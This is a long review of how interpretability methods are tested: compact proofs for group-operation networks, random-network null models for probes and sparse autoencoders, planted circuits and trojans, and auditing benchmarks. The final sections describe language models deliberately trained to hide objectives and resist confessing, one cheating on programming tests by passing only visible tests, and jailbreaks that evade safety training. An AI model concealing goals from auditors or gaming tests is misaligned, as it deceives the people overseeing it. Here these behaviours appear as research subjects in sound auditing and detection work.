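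The same applies to the weights. A quantity that depends only on the coset is often a combination of a few representations, so a network built from cosets will also seem to contain representations. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it only means multiplying 1 and −1.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the teams led by Chughtai and Stander had both described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. The matrices in the standard representation of S₅ permute five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron built from these vectors uses a single representation, as Chughtai's team had found, and its inputs are constant on cosets, as Stander's team had found.

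Wu and colleagues could then write down what a whole group of neurons computes:

score(c) = −Σ [u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v] × max(0, d · (u − v))

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors u and v from the set, including pairs where u = v, and d is a fixed direction. For the right answer, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ leaves v unchanged. The product u · v is then largest when u = v, but those pairs add nothing to the sum because u − v is zero. The right answer therefore avoids the largest penalties.

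For a one-dimensional illustration, take the sign representation with the vectors 1 and −1, and let d = 1. Only the pair u = 1, v = −1 counts, and its second factor is 2. An answer with the right sign scores −(1 × −1) × 2 = 2. An answer with the wrong sign turns v into 1 and scores −(1 × 1) × 2 = −2. (The trained networks use a cheaper version of this for the sign.)

The new explanation also shows why networks learn the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, one for each pair of vectors, and the other needs 100.

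They also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The successful predictions were therefore weaker support for the coset explanation than they had seemed, although a failed prediction would have counted against it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their own explanation with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method uses an explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Checking every input would also prove this, but a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

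Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. In their explanation, each network's only attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. They wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different extents. The table shows three of them, with length measured in arithmetic operations.

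| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | About 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three parts and check each one | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' accuracy is the same in each row. The guarantee gets weaker because the shorter proofs leave out more detail, and a proof must hold even for the most damaging values that the omitted parts could take. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, replaces the unexplained parts of a network with values from random inputs.

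For the group networks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. The program calculates how far the right answer's score leads all others in the idealized network, and how much the real network's scores could differ at most. If the right answer leads by 10 and the difference can shrink that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the difference could shrink the lead by 12, the program can't count that input, even if the network gets it right. The guarantee is valid even when the explanation is false, because the program checks the explanation against the real weights, but a bad explanation gives a weak guarantee.

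They trained 100 networks on S₅. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while the proof based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds. That proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100. The proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction d varied between pairs of vectors, and in others, some pairs were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. All 100 had the properties that the earlier teams had identified, so those properties were not enough to show that anyone understood the whole mechanism.

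The dispute is therefore only partly settled. Wu and colleagues showed how the two earlier explanations fit together and described the full mechanism in about half of their S₅ networks. They caution that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, since they may have been too pessimistic when they turned the coset account into a proof. A good guarantee is strong evidence that the real network stays close to the idealized one. But the theorem is only about accuracy, and it doesn't rule out another explanation that gives an equally good proof.

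*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. The main obstacle to using them on large models is that small errors build up. Suppose 100 components each add an unexplained error of 0.1, up or down. If the errors are independent, the total will typically be about 1, because most of them cancel. A proof that doesn't establish how the errors combine must allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases can make a guarantee useless even when the actual errors are small.

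A proof also needs a formal definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but not for writing a helpful answer.

### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Two teams each proposed one of the rival explanations of group multiplication. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, instead looked for all the explanations that pass the usual tests. To make this possible, they used small networks trained on simple logical functions. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

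Méloux and colleagues followed two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behavior and then work out what its parts mean. They found many circuits that made no errors, and each had more than one valid interpretation. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where interchange interventions have the predicted effects. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and the network matched both perfectly, each in several places.

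One circuit can have two interpretations that both match its output on every input. Suppose a neuron takes inputs A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs A + B. If we read 0 as false and both 1 and 2 as true, the neuron computes "A or B". If we read only 2 as true, it computes "A and B".

More data can't show which explanation is correct, because XOR has only four possible inputs and the researchers had used them all. The explanations also conflict, because Méloux and colleagues counted two as incompatible only if they had the same purpose and level of detail but differed in the algorithm or its location in the network. By contrast, the coset and representation explanations turned out to be partial descriptions of the same neurons.

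We can't tell from these results how many rival explanations would fit a large model. A larger network contains more possible circuits, but its task also has more inputs on which researchers can tell them apart. Méloux and colleagues consider no longer requiring that an explanation be unique, only that it predict the network's behavior or help people control it. That may be enough for many practical purposes, but it isn't enough to show that someone has found the algorithm a network uses.

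## Features found in untrained networks: probes and sparse autoencoders

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested so many places that some would pass by chance, and it did not correct for this.

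*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports the same kind of result for a neural network. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some of each layer's principal components, the combinations of activations that vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive or negative (p < 0.05). A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

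The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and don't expect the correlations to remain significant with it. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random BERT still turns each word into its own list of numbers, so the average over a sentence carries some information about which words it contained. A probe can learn that "terrible" usually means a bad review, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The information is in the activations, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to the network's training.

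### A significance test against random networks

A probe that beats guessing may therefore show very little. The article proposes running the same analysis on B networks with random weights and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on the trained network is 85% accurate, and probes on 4 of 99 random networks do at least as well. Then p = (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. The formula adds 1 to both counts to include the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it would have a 5% chance of being in the top five. With only 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small experiment can get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

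The test does not by itself correct for multiple comparisons, which was the problem in the salmon study. A researcher who tests all 12 of BERT's layers at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent.

The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer.

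The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia language model. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. A probe at the end of the network explained about 38% with random layers and significantly more with trained ones. The trained layers do seem to add some information about geography, but someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed the whole result to them.

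The size of the improvement matters as well as the p-value. A network that beats all 100 random ones gets p = 1/101 whether it is ahead by 0.1 percentage points or by 30. A gap measured in standard deviations can also mislead, because a small gain looks large when the random networks' scores vary little. In the geography task, the last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, which would be a gain of five percentage points if the standard deviation were 0.2 points.

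The choice of null model determines what a significant result means:

| Null model | What it tests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Whether the result depends on training at all |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | Whether it depends on anything learned after the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | Whether it depends on what that block learned |
| Activations randomly rotated | Whether it depends on individual neurons, or any other axes would do |
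| Partly trained network | Whether it was already there earlier in training |
| Shuffled labels | Whether the method would also succeed with meaningless labels |

Some of these combinations are useless. A linear probe can rotate its weights to match rotated activations, so it will do about equally well with or without the rotation.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained and labeled

A probe looks for a property the researcher has chosen, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the properties a network represents without the researcher specifying them. The method assumes that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in its activations and using only a few of these directions at a time. Each activation x would then be a sum of a few directions from a long list.

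The SAE tries to recover that list. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder adds up the features' directions:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j + b_dec

Here z_j is the activation of feature j, d_j is its direction, and f sets most of the activations to zero. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term is the error in the reconstruction x̂, and the second is a penalty for using features. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could use the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, or the third alone with strength 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single direction, so training favors the single direction. Neither term measures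 how the network uses its activations or whether people can understand the features.

Newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k strongest features on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use language models to label them, as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 of the texts that most activated a feature and asked for a short description. They then gave a separate copy of the model the description and 100 other texts, half of which activated the feature, at varying strengths, and had it predict whether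 each text did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, so chance is 50%.

This is better than testing a label only on the strongest examples. But the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random, and, as with GPT-4's neuron labels, random texts will rarely show that a label is too broad.

Researchers usually report the average score over a random sample of features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that this average can be high even when most of the features active on a typical token are incomprehensible. For example, an SAE might have 10,000 features, of which 9,900 each respond to one particular pair of words and the other 100 are incomprehensible but do nearly all the reconstruction. 99% of its features are then easy to label. But if each word pair turns up once in 100,000 tokens and the other 100 features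 are always active, the word-pair features make up only about 0.1% of those active on a typical token. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it is active.

### Features of random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, carried out for SAEs the same kind of check that others had applied to saliency maps. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

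- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, either with or without its trained embeddings
- a control, in which the model was trained but each token's embedding was fresh random noise every time the token appeared

They labeled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model judge whether the tokens marked in a text matched the label. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Standard measures of reconstruction showed a broadly similar pattern. The smallest models showed a gap between trained and random versions, and an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores differed between trained and random one-layer models.

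Labels fail in the control, where a word has no consistent effect on the activations, so the score does measure something. But words do have consistent effects in a random network, because it processes the same word in much the same way each time. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to label, and the label will be accurate whether or not the network has been trained.

Heap and colleagues tested whether the features differed in kind by measuring how widely each one's activation was spread over tokens. They used the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models,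 it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, a difference that the interpretability score did not reflect.

A little algebra suggests why an SAE can work on a random network at all. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Σ a_j f_j, then multiplying it by any weights W gives

Wx = Σ a_j (W f_j)

The directions have changed, but the same few coefficients still describe the activation. If the embeddings of ordinary text already have this structure, random layers may preserve it. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser than their inputs. They leave open which effect matters more.

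Heap and colleagues say that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. They add that the features of a random network could be seen as a faithful description of the simple things it does. They tested one family of models and used one language model to write the labels. They also mention work by Karvonen and colleagues on networks that process chess games, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Unlike many concepts in language, useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to a single rare token.

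In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga takes the result to show that automatic labeling is still poor, and expects it to improve as AI systems write more specific descriptions. The first claim fits the evidence, but more specific labels would not necessarily distinguish trained networks from random ones, since a label such as "the word 'the'" is already as specific as it can be. Measuring what kind of thing the features respond to, as the entropy does, would help more.

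### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

On a real network, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with an SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from a list they had written themselves. It contained 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE, gave each the right number of features, and told it how many should be active on average. They measured

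explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

They also used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to find the SAE direction closest to each true direction. They counted a feature as recovered if the similarity was above 0.8.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four sparse autoencoder designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

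Because the SAE has far more directions than the activations have dimensions, many different combinations of directions come close to any given activation, and the training loss is about the same whichever one the SAE uses. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it strictly limits how many directions the SAE can use for each input, which leaves fewer alternatives.

Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are right. But it may still help to choose between designs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial data whose features tend to occur together in more realistic ways. With 20 active features, the designs came out in the same order on both measures:

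| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The JumpReLU autoencoder explains 84% of the variance, but its directions are on average less than halfway to the right ones on this scale. Four designs are also too few to show that the order would usually agree.

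### Autoencoders with random parts

Whereas Heap and colleagues had randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally, Korznikov and colleagues built their null model for real activations by keeping a trained language model and randomizing part of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, so that only the encoder could learn. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values instead. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or above.

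They compared these with fully trained SAEs on interpretability and two other tests. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews, and measures its accuracy on new texts, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing test copies selected features from one word to another. If the researcher copies the features that encode Tokyo's country into "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

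In the headline comparison, partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained ones. They scored 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72. These figures take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline achieved them all. The results for BatchTopK on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
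|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder, which looks like the strongest evidence, is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has 0.8² = 64% of its squared length along the original direction, and the remaining 36% can be set freely by training. Activations in this model have 2,304 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 to any particular feature. Training can raise this to about 0.6 while keeping the 0.8 similarity to the starting point.

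Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any of the SAE's 73,728 starting directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The soft-frozen SAE therefore can't contain an exact copy of the feature, but it can contain a direction strongly aligned with it.

The editing scores suggest that the learned part of each direction matters a great deal. An edit that changes nothing would score 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone, an average of 0.5. A decoder with entirely random directions scored 0.55, so it could barely edit at all. The soft-frozen version, which could learn part of each direction, scored 0.73.

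However, learning only a small part of each direction is enough to get similar scores. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves about 10% of each direction's squared length free to change, the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. During ordinary training, most directions also stayed close to their random starting points while the SAE made most of its progress in reconstruction. The researchers suggest that a trained SAE may therefore depend much more on its random start than people assume.

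The encoder determines when a feature is active, and it was free to learn in both versions with a restricted decoder. Interpretability and probing depend on when features are active, so the frozen encoder is the fairer null model for those tests. The frozen encoder did worse on both, and only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, although some still seemed to respond to coherent ideas, such as words for kindness. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found something similar in BERT, where the top examples for random directions showed patterns as often as the top examples for neurons did.

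Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of random features, some will line up with the concept by chance, which is the same problem as in the salmon study. Because the random features are computed from a trained model's activations, a chance match can also hold up on new texts.

The researchers compared trained and partly random SAEs 30 times on each measure, across two language models, three layers and two SAE designs. The trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. A reader of the headline figures might overlook these differences. The remaining comparisons don't show that the two kinds of SAE perform equally well, because each used only three training runs, and in some the test could hardly have found a difference.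 On Llama 3 8B, one partly random SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained version.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried TopK on Gemma, and its partly random versions again scored close to the trained one. They conclude that TopK's success on artificial data came from the simplified setup. This doesn't follow if their main argument is right, because then the scores don't measure whether an SAE has found the true features, and similar scores don't show that TopK failed to find them.

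They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and the evidence supports that description. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the partly random versions alongside it and report the gap on each measure separately.

### Are the features basic units?

Even an SAE that clearly beat every null model might not divide the activations the way the network does. Researchers had hoped that SAEs would find a single complete list of features that can't be broken down further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the list is complete and whether its features can be broken down.

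To test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a complete set of features, researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features in the smaller SAE. Others improved its performance when added, so they carried information that it had missed.

Training a second SAE on the directions of an SAE's features tests whether those features can be broken down. In one such test, many features turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller SAE. For example, a large SAE might have a feature for French cheese where a small one has separate features for France and for cheese.

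A network may treat a feature as one thing even if the feature can be divided. For example, a model might have learned French cheese as a single concept, and an analysis of its direction could still find parts shared with France and with cheese. But if the list of features changes with the size of the SAE, a claim that a model "has a feature for" something depends partly on the size the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for basic units in other ways or choosing whatever SAE size suits the task.

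### Tests on practical tasks

Researchers can test whether features are useful even if nobody can check whether they are true. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported trying to use SAEs to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains.

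They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses all the numbers in an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful SAE features should pick up fewer of these differences.

The ordinary probe generalized better than the SAE features. Its AUC was above 0.999 even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't properly separate even the training examples. About 20 features could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

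The SAEs had also lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts but by less than 0.002 on familiar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of this loss.

This doesn't show why the features failed. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, or it may do so in a way that the SAE missed. Smith and colleagues say they are now unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe here. They decided to give SAE research a lower priority, partly because other teams had found similar problems when using SAEs to probe models, steer them and remove knowledge from them. They did not think this result alone was enough to change their plans.

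One of those studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), compared SAEs with other probing methods on many datasets. SAEs sometimes did best on a single dataset. But a method that does worse on average will still do best occasionally, which helps only if researchers can tell in advance when to use it. To test whether they could, Kantamneni and colleagues combined several methods into one classifier and found that including SAEs brought no consistent improvement.

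In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describes being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". The improvements disappeared each time they tried seriously to find a strong baseline. A weak baseline is the practical equivalent of a missing null model, since it can make an SAE look useful.

The Google DeepMind team later extended the same approach to the rest of its work. In the December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and would judge its methods by objective tasks connected to safety goals. He cited Anthropic work in which a simple way of steering a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

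### Features as a source of hypotheses

Smith and colleagues did find one good use for SAEs, which was spotting a flaw in their data. When they looked at which features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. A classifier could have done well by looking for question marks, without detecting harm. They corrected the data before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probe's excellent results partly depended on what they had learned from the SAE.

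This use of SAEs avoids most of the problems above. The feature gave the researchers a hypothesis about the dataset, which they could check by reading the prompts. They didn't have to assume that the feature was a basic unit, that its label was accurate, or that the model used it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction. It calls for significance tests but exempts exploratory work that generates hypotheses.

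An SAE can also suggest something that nobody thought to look for, whereas researchers must choose what to look for before they train a probe. Smith and colleagues still consider SAEs promising for investigating puzzling model behavior, and other researchers use them to audit models for hidden goals.

But SAEs should also be compared with simpler methods when they are used to generate hypotheses. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods were about as good at revealing accidental patterns and poor-quality data. One such method, according to Smith and colleagues, is to run a linear probe over a large collection of ordinary text and read the passages that activate it most. If a probe for harmful requests responded strongly to any text without a question mark, reading those passages might have revealed the same mistake without an SAE.

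## Language models with planted behaviors: tools tested against known answers

For most networks, nobody knows the right explanation, so researchers can only test a proposed one indirectly. If they build a mechanism or behavior into a network, they can check an explanation against what they built. But such a network may be easier or harder to explain than an ordinary one, so a tool's score may depend on how they planted the mechanism or behavior.

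### Networks that contain a known circuit

One approach is to write a network's weights instead of training them. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used for language models. A good interpretability tool should recover that program. But success on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones, because the two look little alike. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero.

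Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small networks to contain a circuit chosen in advance. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs and one was a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. During training, they made the same interchange interventions in the program and in the network, and penalized the network when the outputs differed.

Training a network to match the program when activations inside the circuit are replaced isn't enough by itself, because components outside the circuit can still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up the outputs of three components. The first, which is the only one meant to be in the circuit, outputs 3x + 2, the second x and the third −x. On an input of 1, the total is correctly 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. If we replace the first component's activation with the one from an input of 4, the total is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14,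 as the program predicts. But if we replace the second component's activation instead, the total is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, though it should still be 5. The stricter training in InterpBench also replaces activations outside the circuit and penalizes any resulting change in the output.

The main models passed both checks on all the validation data. But zeroing components outside the circuit still had an effect, and Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may not be "entirely true". A milder explanation is that their training lets a component outside the circuit add a constant to the output. Exchanging activations can't reveal this constant, but zeroing the component removes it, as in the tiny network that Miller and colleagues tested.

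They then scored five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. Earlier researchers had found the two about equally good, but had relied mostly on circuits that people found by hand. ACDC also beat basic attribution patching, but not the version with integrated gradients. However, these networks had very small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained, which may have handicapped some of the gradient-based methods.

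### Planted flaws in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether interpretability tools help people find a flaw in a network. They planted 12 trojans, which are mistakes that a particular trigger sets off, in an image classifier. A smiley-face sticker made the classifier answer "bullfrog", a fork in the picture could make it answer "cicada", and giving the whole picture an elephant-skin texture made it answer "ice cream".

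The researchers tested nine tools that construct images to provoke a given wrong answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single tool led people to the right trigger more than 50% of the time, and none worked on the texture trojans. Showing people the output of all nine tools together gave the highest average success rate, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

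The researchers tested sixteen saliency methods on an easier task, using pictures that already contained the trigger. Most still struggled to highlight the trigger better than an edge detector did.

Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real flaws may be much harder to find. They also doubt that failure on 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey is strong evidence that a tool is worthless.

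### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a language model that they had given a hidden objective and trained to conceal it. The objective was to please reward models, the automated graders used in training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, and Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

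The game is good evidence that investigators can find a hidden objective without being told what to look for. It is weaker evidence for any one tool, because the teams used several techniques and nobody knows how they would have done without the autoencoders. The researchers also couldn't repeat the game with the same people, because they now knew the answer.

### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated investigator

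Bricken and colleagues made the game repeatable later in 2025 by replacing the human teams with AI agents, but they used only the model from the original game. Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to many models. Their benchmark has 14 behaviors, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. They planted each behavior in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using either documents that describe the behavior or conversations that demonstrate it, and either a weaker or a stronger form of training against confessing.

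The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model, and in most runs it gets one extra tool. It writes up to 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Each tool gets 16 runs on each of the 56 models, for a total of 896.

A tool's uplift is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. The most successful tools were black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion has the model continue plain text outside a conversation, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the "automated" versions, another language model generates many varied prompts for the investigator.

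| Tool added to chat | Success rate | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| The same three without automation | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an auditing agent | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

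Honesty steering adds a direction associated with honest answers to the model's activations. It is a white-box tool, meaning one that reads or changes activations. The other white-box tools were a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models that answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which shows which tokens an intermediate activation would favor if it were the final one.

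The five white-box tools helped most on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

How the researchers trained the model affected success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest models, nine of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Automated text completion succeeded 58.0% of the time overall, but its rates were 86.6% and 82.6% on the two kinds of document-trained model and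 averaged only about 31% on those trained on conversations. A tool that makes a model continue documents may be especially good at drawing out what the model learned from documents.

### Why a correct clue may not help

A tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the investigator's results. In one case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the visible tests. The autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The investigator also neglected some tools, never using text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available without automation.

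Misleading evidence can harm an investigation. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator then followed false leads. Despite the steering vector's name, these confessions were not faithful explanations of the models' behavior.

The tools did help with a model that was selectively skeptical about AI regulation. The investigator identified this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two automated black-box tools. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI policy as a topic to ask about. But this model was one of 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, so it isn't an independent test.

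InterpBench compares an explanation with a known circuit, so a false account of the mechanism lowers the score. AuditBench instead checks whether an investigator correctly describes the model's behavior, which is possible with a poor explanation of the network's internals or none at all. Uplift therefore measures whether a tool is useful for this task, and is only indirect evidence that the tool's output is faithful.

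### The same behavior, planted differently

The differences between AuditBench models may arise partly because some show their behavior more often. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difference in frequency when they planted three harmless habits in models with about a billion weights: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it at similar rates, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference model.

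The tools' success still varied widely. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret, and the ranking of methods often changed with the habit, the tool or the original model. For the submarine habit, using different training data also changed the results, even when the method was the same and the models showed the habit at matching rates. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the gaps, although the researchers checked this only for the cake models.

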